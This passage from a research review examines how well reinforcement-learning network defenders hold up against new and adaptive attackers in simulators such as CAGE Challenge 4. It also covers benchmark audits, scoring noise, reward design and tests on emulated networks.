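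Galinkin and colleagues trained four defenders: one against each of the two attacker types, one against a random choice of the two, and a hierarchical one with a sub-policy for each type. In tests on networks of 50 machines, the two defenders trained against both types did best overall. The hierarchical defender won 17.6% of its games on average, and the other won 17.25%. Galinkin and colleagues conclude that skills learned against one type transfer to the other, though imperfectly.

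The more important result is that no defender won more than 4.6% of its games against the APT attacker, not even the one trained only against it. Galinkin and colleagues partly blame the poor alerts they gave the defender. They also infer that the APT attacker learned to find its target quickly, which makes it a poor model of an intruder who hides for months. Because every defender nearly always lost to this attacker, we can't learn much from these games about generalisation to it. The attacker's "0-day attack" move was available throughout training, so it didn't test the defenders on an unknown technique.

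Nyberg and colleagues provide a cleaner test of a new attack strategy. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to reach its targets as efficiently as possible, without the defenders from their other experiment, then tested those defenders against it. All of them, including the hand-written rule, did significantly worse than against the scripted attackers. The learned attacker tended to take a route through software vulnerabilities that was faster and had fewer steps that could raise an alert. Since its training did not involve the defenders, an efficient attack can be enough to get past a defence that learned from inefficient ones.

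### Trident: attackers trained against each defender

Trident, released by Masukawa and colleagues in August 2026, is the most demanding published test of CAGE Challenge 4 defenders. They froze four trained defender teams, so that none could learn during the test, and trained a separate attacker against each.

One language model summarises logs of earlier attacks, a second proposes a strategy, and a third turns the strategy into a program. The program plays a full episode against the defenders, and its success determines the reward for the strategy model, the only one of the three that learns. The program can only change which machines the benchmark's attacker prefers and how likely the attacker is to take each of its existing actions. In one published example, the attacker gave higher priority to machines it already had access to, while the standard script treated all machines equally.

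Each result is an average over three independent runs, each with 500 random episodes of 500 steps. For comparison, Masukawa and colleagues also used plain PPO to train an attacker that chose actions one at a time.

| Defenders | Standard script | Plain PPO attacker | Trident attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −202 | −311 (54%) | −2,084 (930%) |
| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −272 (105%) | −850 (541%) |
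| A second H-MARL variant | −941 | −315 (−67%) | −2,242 (138%) |
| Independent PPO defenders | −171 | −262 (53%) | −1,717 (903%) |
| Average of the percentages | | 36% | 628% |

(Masukawa and colleagues label the second team HMARL3. Its score against the script matches that of H-MARL Expert.)

Because the scores are negative, the percentages give the growth in the defenders' *loss*, which has no upper limit. KEEP's loss rose by about 1,881 points, which is 930% of the original 202, so the new loss is about 10.3 times the old one.

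The same increase in points is a larger percentage for a defender that started with a small loss. The second H-MARL variant lost an extra 1,301 points, an increase of 138%, while H-MARL Expert lost an extra 717, an increase of 541%. The 628% average gives each team's percentage equal weight. The combined loss of all four teams rose from 1,447 to 6,892 points, or 376%. Both figures show a severe failure, but they don't show that the defenders had become useless. A defender that does nothing loses about 6,593 points against the standard script. Masukawa and colleagues don't report the equivalent loss against Trident, so it is unclear how much protection the defenders still gave.

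They also tested Trident in Cyberwheel, on a network of 15 machines with one defender. Scores there are positive, and the defender's fell 99%, from 4,575 to 36. This drop isn't on the same scale as the 628% one, because a positive score can't fall by more than 100% without going below zero.

The plain PPO attacker trained for 4 million simulator steps, over three times as many as Trident's 1.2 million, but increased the defenders' losses by only 36% on average. Against the second H-MARL variant, it did worse than the script it was meant to improve on, reducing the defenders' loss by two-thirds. As in equilibrium computation, a trained attacker gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A researcher who used only this one would have concluded that KEEP was fairly robust.

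The ranking of attackers also changed with the simulator. In Cyberwheel, plain PPO lowered the defender's score to −66, slightly further than Trident did. Testing against several kinds of attacker is therefore safer than using only the one that did best in an earlier study.

Some of the weakness appeared even when the attacker hadn't been trained against the defenders. The small language model that proposes Trident's strategies, used in the same set-up but without reinforcement learning, increased losses by 183% on average and lowered H-MARL Expert's score from −133 to −598. This comparison counts only the programs that ran without errors, which makes the untrained model look better than it is. The result still fits Nyberg and colleagues' finding that a sensible attacker can do much more damage than the scripts used in training.

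*Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024), which introduced H-MARL, reports that the method generalises across various attacker behaviours. That claim does not hold for attackers in general, because Trident increased H-MARL Expert's loss more than sixfold using the benchmark's own actions. H-MARL Expert still held up best of the four in absolute terms, perhaps because a person wrote its master policy, but Masukawa and colleagues did not test that explanation.

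*No One Architecture Fits All* also reports tests of learned attackers against an H-MARL Expert team. One hierarchical attacker caused a disruption in 68.5% of 200 episodes, and the defenders detected it about once every nine episodes. The standard script also disrupts services in some episodes, so the 68.5% figure doesn't measure how much learning helped the attacker. The low detection rate is more worrying if the goal is to stop an APT, because a defender has to notice an intruder before it can respond.

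Trident's test was one-sided because only the attacker could adapt. Real organisations change their defences after an attack, although they have no reason to if an APT stays hidden.

Each attacker also trained against its own target for about 2,400 episodes. A real intruder rarely gets that much practice. It would need a copy of the defence, which is realistic if the defender is published or sold commercially but less so if an organisation trains it privately. Keeping the defence private would offer little protection if an attacker trained against one team also beat the other three, but Masukawa and colleagues don't report whether it does.

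Finally, every attack used only actions available in the simulator, which limits what the result shows about real networks. Even so, the defenders lost to a rearrangement of actions they had seen throughout training. An attacker with additional actions could do at least as well, since it could ignore the extra ones.

All four teams had trained against a scripted attacker, so Trident shows that this way of training leaves exploitable weaknesses. It doesn't show whether training against varied scripts or a learning attacker would have removed them.

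### Actions missing from training

Tests on new attack techniques are very rare. CyGym's private exploits come from a distribution that the defender knows, and the HAMARL paper reports no separate results for its promised tests on unfamiliar attacks. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) comes closest to a real test.

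Potteiger and colleagues tested two finished defenders for CAGE Challenge 2, KEEP and the Cardiff defender, against attackers with two new actions. One floods a machine with traffic, which disrupts its services and can distract the defender. The other is a stealthy exploit that monitoring detects 10% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary one. No existing attack script used these actions, so they trained new attackers with PPO. They rewarded progress through the stages of an attack, such as reaching the next subnet, and chose the best of four training runs.

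The table shows the share of time steps in which the attacker disrupted the critical server, followed by KEEP's score. The last column is for a KEEP defender retrained against the new attacker and the two old scripts together.

| Attacker's actions | Success against Cardiff | Success against KEEP | KEEP's score | KEEP's score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 66% | 0% | −42.1 | −35.9 |
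| Flooding added | 61% | 43% | −392.4 | −21.3 |
| Stealthy exploit added | 72% | 71% | −757.5 | −55.2 |
| Both added | 67% | 63% | −894.1 | −39.7 |

The first row separates the effect of a new strategy from the effect of new actions. An attacker trained with only the original actions did KEEP little harm. KEEP scored −42.1 against this attacker, compared with about −15 and −17 against the two scripts, and the attacker never disrupted the critical server. The new actions made KEEP's loss about 21 times larger. The Cardiff defender was already vulnerable to a new strategy. The attacker succeeded 66% of the time with the original actions, and adding both new ones made almost no difference. A defender that resists new strategies can therefore still fail against a new action, so each needs its own test.

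The attacker's success also depended on the reward used in training. An attacker that Potteiger and colleagues trained on the simulator's ordinary reward succeeded 3% of the time against Cardiff with the original actions, compared with 66% for the attacker trained on the more detailed reward.

With both new actions available, retraining raised KEEP's score from −894.1 to −39.7, and the attacker no longer disrupted the critical server. Against the old scripts, the retrained KEEP lost only a few points more than before. These results are encouraging for an organisation that learns about a new technique and can add it to a simulator.

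But Potteiger and colleagues tested the retrained defender only against the attacker it had retrained against and the two old scripts. They did not train a new attacker against it, so they may have completed only one round of the self-play cycle. The defender could also adapt only after losing to the new technique, or at least receiving information about it, which is a problem for APT defence.

Even these new actions differ fairly little from the ones used in training. The stealthy exploit does the same thing as the ordinary one but is harder to notice. A stolen password or a misconfigured mobile network would give the attacker a different way in, and might leave no trace in the defender's observations. In that case, the defender would need new sensors or new responses before retraining.

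The next table sorts the studies by what they changed between training and testing.

| Study | Defending agents | New layout | New pace or order | Attacker trained against the finished defender | Missing action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolk and colleagues | 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| King and colleagues | 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Dudman and Bull | 5 | Fresh draws only | No | No | No |
| Cadet and colleagues (PoolFlip) | 1 | No | Yes | No | No |
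| Galinkin and colleagues | 1 | Fresh draws only | Yes, through a new goal | No | No |
| Nyberg and colleagues | 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Masukawa and colleagues | 5 in CAGE Challenge 4, 1 in Cyberwheel | Fresh draws only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Potteiger and colleagues | 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of these studies tests a team of defenders against an action missing from its training. A team might do better than a single defender, because one member could notice the effects of an attack that another missed. It might also do worse, if its members learned to rely on each other's usual responses.

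### An experiment that would compare the training methods

These studies show that defenders trained on one or two scripts are often fragile. They don't show which other way of training would be better, because no study has put defenders from the main approaches through the same tests. Such an experiment could use CAGE Challenge 4 and train three groups of teams with the same neural network and the same number of simulator steps:

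- teams that cooperate against the standard script
- teams that cooperate against a varied set of scripts
- teams that train against attackers that learn.

Each group would need several training runs, since one lucky run can decide a close comparison. All the finished teams would then face the same held-out attackers. These should include scripts no team had met, learned attackers from a separate project, and at least one attacker with an action the researchers had withheld from every team. A held-out attacker doesn't have to take much effort to build. Rice and colleagues, for example, use a hand-edited version of the standard script in their audit.

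The researchers would also test each finished team against new adaptive attackers trained to beat it. They would train these attackers with more than one method, use the same training budget for each, and report the worst result. Plain PPO alone would be too weak, as the Trident results show. Comparing the teams with an undefended network and a good hand-written rule, such as PUNCH Cyber's, would make their losses easier to interpret. Nobody has yet published results for that rule against an attacker trained to beat it.

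Comparing teams trained against varied scripts with teams trained against learning attackers would be the most informative test, because it would show whether variety alone is enough. If the teams trained against learning attackers lost less to new adaptive attackers, that would be the first direct evidence in this field that the adversarial paradigm produces stronger teams. If both groups failed against the withheld action, more training of either kind would help less than better sensors and faster updates.

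Much of the material for these tests already exists. Masukawa and colleagues used 12 scripted attackers for CAGE Challenge 4 to generate data for Trident. Some of the scripts concentrate on network A, some on network B, and others on causing disruption. Researchers could train on the scripts that target network A and test on those that target network B.

The amount of simulation would also be manageable. Each Trident attacker needed 1.2 million training steps, so training one against each of 15 teams would take 18 million. That is about 7% of the 250 million steps (500,000 episodes) that Masukawa and colleagues used to train their copy of KEEP, although the language models would require additional computation.

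## Audits of the benchmarks and reviews of research method

The experiment proposed above would compare training methods on CAGE Challenge 4, which makes sense only if a difference in score reflects a difference in defence. In November 2026, Rice and colleagues published an audit that examines whether it does. They had built a tool to measure how much a human supervisor could add to a learned defender, and found that they first needed to know what the benchmark's scores measured.

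The audit covered KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two CAGE Challenge 4 defenders with released code and trained policies. Neither has the highest known score. The challenge winner scored −113.81, but no code or trained policy was released for any of the four entries ahead of KEEP, so later papers compare their results with those of the defenders that can be run.

The audit's reruns, cited earlier, support both published scores. Each score falls within the audit's 95% interval, which is −202.6 to −180.1 for KEEP and −140.6 to −122.1 for H-MARL Expert, based on four runs of 100 episodes each. H-MARL Expert clearly scores better, but most of its lead comes from the undocumented one-point penalty for each restore.

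### Charges for orders that never run

Dudman and Bull had noticed during training that the simulator silently discards any order a defender gives while it is still busy. Rice and colleagues found that the team still loses one point for a discarded restore, the same as for a restore that runs. If a defender orders a restore and repeats the order on each of the next three steps because the alarm is still on, the simulator carries out one restore but deducts four points.

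The observation that the challenge documents doesn't include whether a defender is busy, so a defender built on it has to keep track of time itself. KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid the problem because their own code reads a hidden busy signal. Rice and colleagues switched that check off and ran both defenders on the same 100 episodes:

| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the busy check | −187.32 | −136.43 |
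| Score without it | −286.90 | −282.41 |
| Restores ordered per episode, with the check | 77.46 | 37.20 |
| Share of the loss due to the restore charge, with the check | 41.4% | 27.3% |

H-MARL Expert carried out the same actions at every step of every episode with or without the check. It lost 146 more points without the check, all from penalties for orders that had no effect. If neither defender had used the check, their scores would have differed by only 4.5 points.

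With the check on, H-MARL Expert leads KEEP by 50.9 points, and 40.3 of those points come from KEEP ordering more restores. The lead is still an achievement, since reinstalling a machine has real drawbacks and a good defender should do it sparingly. But the size of the lead depends on the penalty for each restore, which the benchmark's designers chose. With a penalty of half a point per restore, the same behaviour would have put the defenders about 31 points apart.

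The maintainers say the dropping of orders is intentional. After a 2024 report about how the simulator tracks restore costs, they wrote that they would probably leave the code alone because changing it would make agents impossible to compare after the challenge. According to another report, which is still open, the evaluation script adds up the reward returned by each entry's own code, so an entry could change its own score. Rice and colleagues don't suggest that anyone has done so.

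Dropped orders may also have made language models look like worse defenders than they are. Castro and colleagues grouped 499 decisions by their language-model defender according to the reasons it gave. In one group of 101 decisions, the defender ordered an analysis while it was still placing a decoy. The simulator discards such orders while the defender is busy.

### How much of a score is chance

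The evaluation script fixes the random seed for the simulated network but not for KEEP's action sampling, so running the same command twice gives different scores.

Rice and colleagues ran KEEP four times on the same 100 episodes to separate variation between episodes from variation within them. Differences between episodes, such as an awkward network layout, had a standard deviation of 21.03 points. Within an episode, the policy's random draws and their effects had a standard deviation of 59.39 points. They account for 88.9% of the total variance (21.03² + 59.39², or about 3,969). The 95% interval for that share is wide, from 72% to almost 100%, because a few extreme episodes account for much of the variation.

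These figures give the uncertainty of a published score. The standard deviation of one episode is √3,969 = 63 points, so the mean of 100 episodes has a standard error of 63/√100 = 6.3. For the difference between two independent means with the same noise, it is

√(6.3² + 6.3²) ≈ 8.9.

The top two entries on the leaderboard scored −113.81 and −118.46. The 4.65-point gap is about half a standard error. If both defenders were equally good and their scores varied as much as KEEP's, a gap at least that large would appear about 60% of the time, so the ranking doesn't show which is better. The organisers would have needed roughly 1,500 episodes per entry for a gap of that size to reach two standard errors.

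The gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert is too large to be noise, but some of ACDZero's results are less certain. The ACDZero paper reports a standard deviation of 21 points for KEEP, while Rice and colleagues measured between 49 and 83 for KEEP's released policy. If ACDZero's scores vary as much as KEEP's, the 9- and 12-point effects of two of its components are within the noise.

How the defender picks its actions matters even more. When KEEP always took its most probable action instead of sampling one, its score fell from −187 to −552. A paper that doesn't specify which method it used could therefore misstate KEEP's strength by a factor of about three.

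### Retraining the same defender

Running a trained policy many times shows how well that policy does, but not how well the training method usually does. Rice and colleagues therefore trained KEEP again from scratch. They first had to fix its trainer, which started every training episode from the same network layout. The trainer also learned from only five of the 25 episodes it generated in each round, and they kept that number at five.

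Three training runs that differed only in their random seeds finished at −316.7, −218.7 and −190.0 after 2,000 rounds. The best run matched the released policy, so KEEP's published score is attainable. But the spread of 127 points is about twice the gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert. A researcher who compared the best run with the worst could report a 40% reduction in loss without changing the method. Two runs were still improving when training stopped, so part of the spread may reflect how quickly each run learned.

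Short training runs can be misleading. KEEP's trainer normally checks whether a defender is busy and skips the steps on which it is. Rice and colleagues trained four pairs of defenders, one in each pair with this check and one without. After 100 rounds, or 250,000 simulator steps, the defender without the check was ahead in all four pairs. From 200 rounds on, it was behind in all four, by 63 to 460 points. This is a reason for caution about Wang and Dechene's comparison of central and independent critics, whose runs lasted at most 50,000 steps.

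### A hand-edited attacker

Rice and colleagues also edited the standard script to make a more damaging attacker, which they call Wrecker. It has the same actions, and they used no training or language model to make it. Once Wrecker knows a machine's services, the probability that it exploits the machine is 80%, up from 50%, and the probability that it then escalates to full control is 90%, also up from 50%. With full control, it spends almost all its time disrupting services and degrading machines, even if it hasn't finished scanning the zone. It also returns to machines it already controls, which get 64% of the weight when it chooses its next target.

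Both defenders lost about six times as much as against the standard script. KEEP fell to −1,116 and H-MARL Expert to −843. Intermediate versions of the attacker show which edit did the most damage:

| Attacker's action probabilities | Weight on machines it fully controls | KEEP's score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None, random choice | −187 |
| Edited | None, random choice | −317 |
| Edited | 4% | −325 |
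| Edited | 16% | −539 |
| Edited | 32% | −773 |
| Edited | 48% | −928 |
| Edited | 64% | −1,116 |

Faster attacks alone raised KEEP's loss by about 70%. Most of the remaining increase came from the attacker returning to machines it already held, which the standard scripted attacker does only by chance. KEEP is slow to recover machines, taking 59 steps each on average as measured in ACDZero, and this gives such an attacker plenty of time.

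Trident's trained attacker did even more damage to KEEP, but Wrecker requires editing only a few numbers, so any future study could include it as a test.

Other edited scripts are much easier to defend against. Rice and colleagues ran KEEP against eight scripted attackers from Trident, and KEEP scored better against seven of them than against the standard script. Its scores ranged from −99 to −206. A team trained on a varied set of scripts could therefore face mostly easy opponents. A fair comparison between varied scripts and learning attackers would need varied scripts that are also hard to defend against.

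Wrecker also exposed a mistake in the researchers' own early work. They had added a supervisor, a simple rule that knew which machines the attacker held and ordered restores. It gave orders to agents that were still busy, so only 61% of its orders took effect for KEEP and 36% for H-MARL Expert, whose agents were busy more often. The supervisor appeared to recover 49% of the extra loss that Wrecker caused KEEP but only 14% for H-MARL Expert, which made a hierarchy of policies seem harder to direct. When it waited for each agent to become free, it recovered 67% for KEEP and 59% for H-MARL Expert. Researchers who put a human or a language model in charge of these defenders could easily make the same mistake.

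### Comparisons that leave out the details

Papers on this benchmark sometimes report *recovery precision*, the share of recovery actions taken on compromised machines. Rice and colleagues found that KEEP's restores were correct 45.6% of the time if "correct" means the attacker was on the machine just before the restore finished. The figure rises to 71.6% if it is enough that the defender had received an alert about the machine since last cleaning it. ACDZero's paper reports 61% for KEEP and 71% for ACDZero but doesn't define a correct recovery, so these figures can't establish which defender recovers machines more precisely.

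Alerts in this simulator are a poor guide to which machines the attacker holds. In supervised runs against Wrecker, the attacker was present on machines with an outstanding alert 28% of the time, compared with 20% for all the defenders' machines. More than half of the time that the attacker held a machine, there was no outstanding alert.

Rice and colleagues then checked the challenge leaderboard and the comparison tables of four 2026 papers. None gave all the information needed to compare the scores. HC-MARL, for example, uses seven defenders instead of the benchmark's five. Its published action counts include about 230 restores per episode, and the penalties for those restores alone would exceed the total loss of 146 points reported for the same design. Either the scores leave out the restore penalty, or the scored runs used far fewer restores than the published counts suggest. Rice and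 colleagues had not asked the HC-MARL researchers which explanation is right.

They recommend that anyone who publishes a CAGE Challenge 4 score disclose five things:

- **The defender:** the exact trained policy and code version, and whether it is the released policy or a retrained one.
- **Sampling and spread:** how the policy picks actions, the random seeds, the number of episodes, and what the reported spread measures.
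- **The scoring rule and scenario:** what earned or lost points, and for a precision figure, what counted as correct.
- **The attacker:** which script or trained policy the defender faced.
- **Counting:** whether action counts refer to orders or completed actions, how many restores the defender ordered and completed, and whether the simulator charged for all of them.

Most of this can be written in a paragraph. Retraining a defender several times takes much more work, but the three KEEP runs suggest that it matters more for comparing methods.

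The audit covers one benchmark and two learned defenders. Its supervisor was a program, so the results don't show how a human supervisor would do. Rice and colleagues also did not test a defender built only on the documented observation, the kind most exposed to penalties for dropped orders. The retraining results come from three or four seeds.

CAGE Challenge 2 can't drop orders in this way because each action takes one step, but it had other faults. In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) found that it treated one type of decoy as another, did not reliably penalise the defender for some kinds of exploit, and often failed to show intrusions on certain machines. Studies that used the original version, such as Wolk and colleagues', may have trained defenders to work around these faults. Emerson and colleagues released a corrected version and a much faster reimplementation, MiniCAGE.

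### Eleven pitfalls in single-agent research

Problems like these are common in related work. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers published between 2018 and 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning to security. Two reviewers checked each paper for 11 pitfalls. Every paper had at least two of them, fully or partly, and the average was 5.8.

The review excluded multi-agent systems, so its percentages can't be applied to the studies of defender teams or co-training. Only seven of its 66 papers were about autonomous network defence. The reviewers chose papers that were from leading venues or had many citations, and these may not be typical of the field. The review is most useful here as a list of things to check.

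Two-thirds of the papers didn't adequately examine how results vary between training runs, and 58% didn't consider it at all. McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five runs, and 20 or more for stronger claims. Among the multi-agent studies, Wang and Dechene trained each method 25 times, Wiebe and Rigoni and colleagues five times, and Contractor three times, while the MetaDOAR experiments used two runs per method.

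The reviewers also looked at how papers evaluated their agents and whether the results could apply to a deployed system:

| Pitfall | Clearly present | Partly present |
|---|---|---|
| Weak case for using deep reinforcement learning instead of a simpler method | 12% | 32% |
| Improvement may come from extra information or abilities, not from learning | 23% | 27% |
| Oversimplified environment | 18% | 23% |
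| Assumptions that real systems can't satisfy | 15% | 14% |
| Failure to deal with an environment that changes over time | 35% | 20% |

The second pitfall also applies to CAGE Challenge 4. PUNCH Cyber's successful rule used information that the standard observation lacks, and DIAL's defenders had a different set of actions from the teams they beat. McFadden and colleagues recommend giving all methods the same information and actions, and including an agent that acts at random, to find out how much learning contributes.

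The last pitfall, non-stationarity, is the most relevant to APTs. The commonest unaddressed change was in the behaviour of other parties, such as an attacker that the researchers assume will never adapt. To illustrate the effect, McFadden and colleagues trained defenders in MiniCAGE against the direct B-Line attacker, the more thorough Meander attacker, or a mixture of both, then tested each defender on all three:

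| Trained against | Score against B-Line | Score against Meander | Score against the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-Line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Mixture | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

A defender trained against one script did badly against the other. A defender trained against both avoided the worst failures, but scored about 20 points lower against each script than that script's specialist. On the mixture, it led the B-Line specialist by 1.2 points, which is well within the error margins. It had met both attackers in training, so the experiment supports using varied scripts but doesn't test the defender against an unfamiliar one. McFadden and colleagues recommend such tests and suggest training against adaptive attackers where appropriate.

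### Simpler rewards

The restore penalty is one of many reward values that a simulator's designers have to set. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) tested whether such detailed rewards help. They trained a single defender against a fixed attacker in Yawning Titan networks of 2 to 50 machines and in MiniCAGE, with 25 training runs per setting.

A defender's score depends on its reward, so comparing defenders with different rewards requires another measure. Bates and colleagues counted the compromised machines at each step, including those that the attacker took and the defender recovered within the same step, which ordinary scores leave out. The table gives the average count for defenders trained with PPO, and a lower count is better.

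| Reward | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| A point for each step with no compromise | 2.69 | 1.29 |
| The same, minus a point for each step with the worst outcome | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| Only the penalty for the worst outcome | 10.29 | 2.77 |
| The detailed standard reward | 6.21 | 1.41 |

In Yawning Titan, the worst outcome is the loss of every machine, and in MiniCAGE it is the disruption of the critical server. Penalizing only the worst outcome works badly because a defender receives the penalty less often as it improves, and so has little left to learn from.

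Rewarding a clean network worked much better than the standard reward in Yawning Titan and slightly better in MiniCAGE. Defenders trained this way in MiniCAGE also restored machines less often, although their reward did not penalize restoring. The attacker gained full control of machines in the enterprise subnet 1.3 times per episode, compared with 21.8 under the standard reward.

Bates and colleagues conclude that simple rewards give safer policies, but their MiniCAGE results are mixed. In the worst 5% of cases, the defender rewarded for a clean network had 3.1 compromised machines on average, compared with 2.0 for the standard defender. The attacker also disrupted the critical server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 against the standard defender. An organisation that mainly fears an APT reaching one particular server might prefer the standard defender.

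Nobody has shown that the simple reward would work for a team. Bates and colleagues note that work on CAGE Challenge 4 has kept the default reward without examining its effect. Their method depends on the defender often finding the network clean, and in their simulators each episode starts in or near that state. In CAGE Challenge 4, where the attacker has a permanent foothold and phishing creates others, a team might almost never earn the reward. When it did, the reward would barely indicate what each of the five defenders had contributed. Rewarding each defender for a clean zone would be more practical, but Rigoni and colleagues found that zone rewards can also make teams perform worse.

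Some researchers now use language models to design or supplement rewards. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) uses one to design the rewards of both attacker and defender. *Ask the Expert* (2026) consults one periodically during training and adds a small bonus to the reward. It tests the result against two scripted attackers in CAGE Challenges 1 and 2. Because rewards differ between such methods, it would be fairer to compare them by the number of compromised machines.

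### Time, turns and long campaigns

Simulators also have to divide continuous activity into steps, and the order of moves within a step can change the result. McFadden and colleagues trained a defender in MiniCAGE that always moved before the attacker. It scored −17.2 in that order and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. In Yawning Titan, Bates and colleagues found that, with the standard reward, the average number of compromised machines rose from 5.7 when the attacker always moved first to 13.2 when the order was random, which sometimes let the attacker move twice in a row. Real attackers don't take turns, and both results suggest that defenders trained with a fixed order may be learning to exploit that order.

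In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) discuss this and other design choices, drawing on a November 2025 workshop of 25 experts from universities, companies and government. They advise avoiding fixed turns where possible, and otherwise testing how much a defender depends on them. Their recommendations are expert judgement, not experimental results, and focus on single defenders.

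Their advice on episode length matters most for APTs. A defender trained in a simulator that resets after a fixed number of steps can't learn about consequences that would come after the reset. If a five-step restore in CAGE Challenge 4 represents an hour's work, a step is 12 minutes and a 500-step episode lasts about four days. At that rate, the Polish campaign, which ran from March to December, would take more than 30,000 steps. Hicks and colleagues recommend considering open-ended simulations for such attackers. They also point to earlier work by Kim Hammar and Rolf Stadler, in which the defender decides only when to intervene. This makes a long campaign easier to learn from, but leaves out the choice of where and how to respond.

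Hicks and colleagues also want simulators to support attackers that change strategy or learn alongside the defender. Nyberg and colleagues similarly argue for training both sides in one simulator, because an attacker that learns to beat the defenders can then be added to the pool of attackers they train against.

*NetForge RL* (2026) presents a simulator with many of these features. Three defenders protect separate zones of a network, using synthetic security logs instead of the simulator's true state. Actions take time, the attacker can learn through self-play, and a set of scenarios is reserved for testing. Runs with the same random seed are identical, and the evaluation program reports 95% confidence intervals. A faster version runs about 250,000 steps per second on ordinary processors, which would make it much faster to train each method many times. This version simplifies how the network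 changes from step to step, so researchers would need to confirm its results in the full simulator.

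## Evidence from recorded attacks, emulated networks and operational use

The designers of every simulator described so far decided what an attack looks like and which alerts it causes. Tests that use logs from attacked machines, or virtual machines running real software, depend less on the designers' judgement. Researchers have tested learned defenders in both ways, but rarely in teams.

### Detectors that vote on recorded attacks

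Benabderrahmane and Rawhan (2025), in *Attackers Strike Back?*, trained a group of classifiers on logs from Transparent Computing, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The programme recorded activity on BSD, Windows, Linux and Android machines during staged APT-style attacks. Each record describes one process by yes-or-no features, such as whether it opened a file. A neural network compresses and reconstructs the record, and a large reconstruction error counts as a sign of unusual behaviour. Several agents, including ones trained with Q-learning and PPO, then label the process as benign or APT, and the system combines their votes.

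Attacks are realistically rare in this data. One BSD dataset contains 13 malicious processes among 76,903, and one Windows dataset contains 8 among 17,569.

An agent earns 1 point for a correct label and loses 1 for a false alarm and 2 for a missed attack. Every outcome also carries a bonus proportional to the reconstruction error. Benabderrahmane and Rawhan describe the transitions as "stateless", which means that the next record doesn't depend on the agent's answer. The best answer is therefore the one with the higher immediate reward. If p is the probability that a process is malicious, the average rewards are:

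Label it APT: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Label it benign: (1 − p) − 2p = 1 − 3p

The APT label has the higher expected reward when p, the probability of an APT, is above 0.4. The bonus does not affect this threshold because it is the same for both answers. An ordinary classifier with a 40% threshold would make the same decisions, so the task involves no planning for reinforcement learning to do.

It also can't test a response, because the votes change nothing in the log and a recorded attacker can't react to them. The DIFT experiment avoided this problem by using its log only to build the map for a simulated game.

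When an agent is unsure about a test record, the published procedure looks up the true label and retrains the agent on it. This imitates help from a human analyst, but it would inflate any later detection score on the same records.

### DeepStage: responding on virtual machines

In *DeepStage*, Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026) tested a defender whose actions change real machines. Their testbed has six virtual Linux machines with web and remote-login services, plus a seventh for the attacker. The defender works as follows:

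1. Every five minutes, it combines logs from the machines with network alerts in a provenance graph. The nodes are processes, files, network sockets and alerts, and the edges show which of them caused or passed data to which.
2. A graph neural network compresses the graph into 128 numbers.
3. A network with memory reads the sequence of these summaries and estimates the attacker's stage. It gives a probability to each of seven options: no attack, reconnaissance, initial compromise, privilege escalation, lateral movement, command and control, and exfiltration (copying data out).
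4. A master policy uses this estimate to choose a sub-policy, which picks one of 29 actions. PPO trains both levels.

DeepStage trains a single defender that observes the whole network. Its master policy and sub-policies are parts of that one agent, so the results provide no evidence about cooperation between agents.

The list of actions suits an APT better than the one in CAGE Challenge 4, because the defender can reset passwords, end login sessions and lock accounts. Each action has a cost for the disruption it causes, from 0.01 for ordinary monitoring to 0.30 for a password reset and 0.90 for returning a machine to an earlier snapshot. The reward at stage k is

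R = αₖS − 0.1βₖC,

where C is the action's cost. S is 1 if the attacker falls back to an earlier stage, 0.5 if it stays where it is and 0 if it advances. Phan and colleagues say that the weights α and β make the defender cautious early in an attack and forceful later. But in their published settings both weights rise together, and α/β stays between 0.94 and 1.14 at every stage of an attack. The late stages count for more, but they hardly justify more disruption per unit of security.

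The reward also perversely gives the defender more for holding an attacker at the exfiltration stage (about 1 point per step) than for a clean network (0.15). A rising reward during training is therefore weak evidence of better defence, and the separate measure of success below is more useful.

Phan and colleagues ran the attacks with Caldera, a MITRE tool that carries out ATT&CK techniques automatically. They started from ten playbooks and generated random variants of each. They compared DeepStage with a version whose stage weights were all 1, and with an earlier learned defender that uses a fixed map of vulnerabilities. "Mitigation" is the share of attacks that the defender kept from reaching critical stages such as command and control or exfiltration.

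| Defender | Average F1 over six stages | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier defender with a fixed map | 0.728 | 68.5% |
| DeepStage with equal weights | 0.797 | 76.7% |
| DeepStage | 0.887 | 84.7% |

These results on real software are promising, but several gaps make them hard to interpret. Phan and colleagues did not measure how often the attacks failed with no defender, so some of the 84.7% may not be due to DeepStage. They also did not compare DeepStage with a fixed response playbook, the method that organisations use now. The earlier defender had 11 actions instead of 29 and a different view of the network, so its lower score doesn't isolate the effect of the learning method. The version with equal weights still appears to receive the stage estimates, so that comparison tests the reward weights and not the value of knowing the stage. The paper gives no figures for variation between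 training runs.

The test attacks came from the same ten playbooks as the training attacks, and the set-up does not let the attacker learn from the defence. DeepStage faced at most new combinations of known actions, under the classification in the section on unfamiliar attackers.

It is also unclear how much of the training took place against live machines. DeepStage trained for 2,000 episodes of 50 to 100 steps, which would take 11 to 23 months on one testbed at five minutes per step. Phan and colleagues don't explain how they shortened this. If they replayed recorded telemetry for part of the training, the attacker could not have reacted to the defender during that part.

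### Moving a policy out of its simulator

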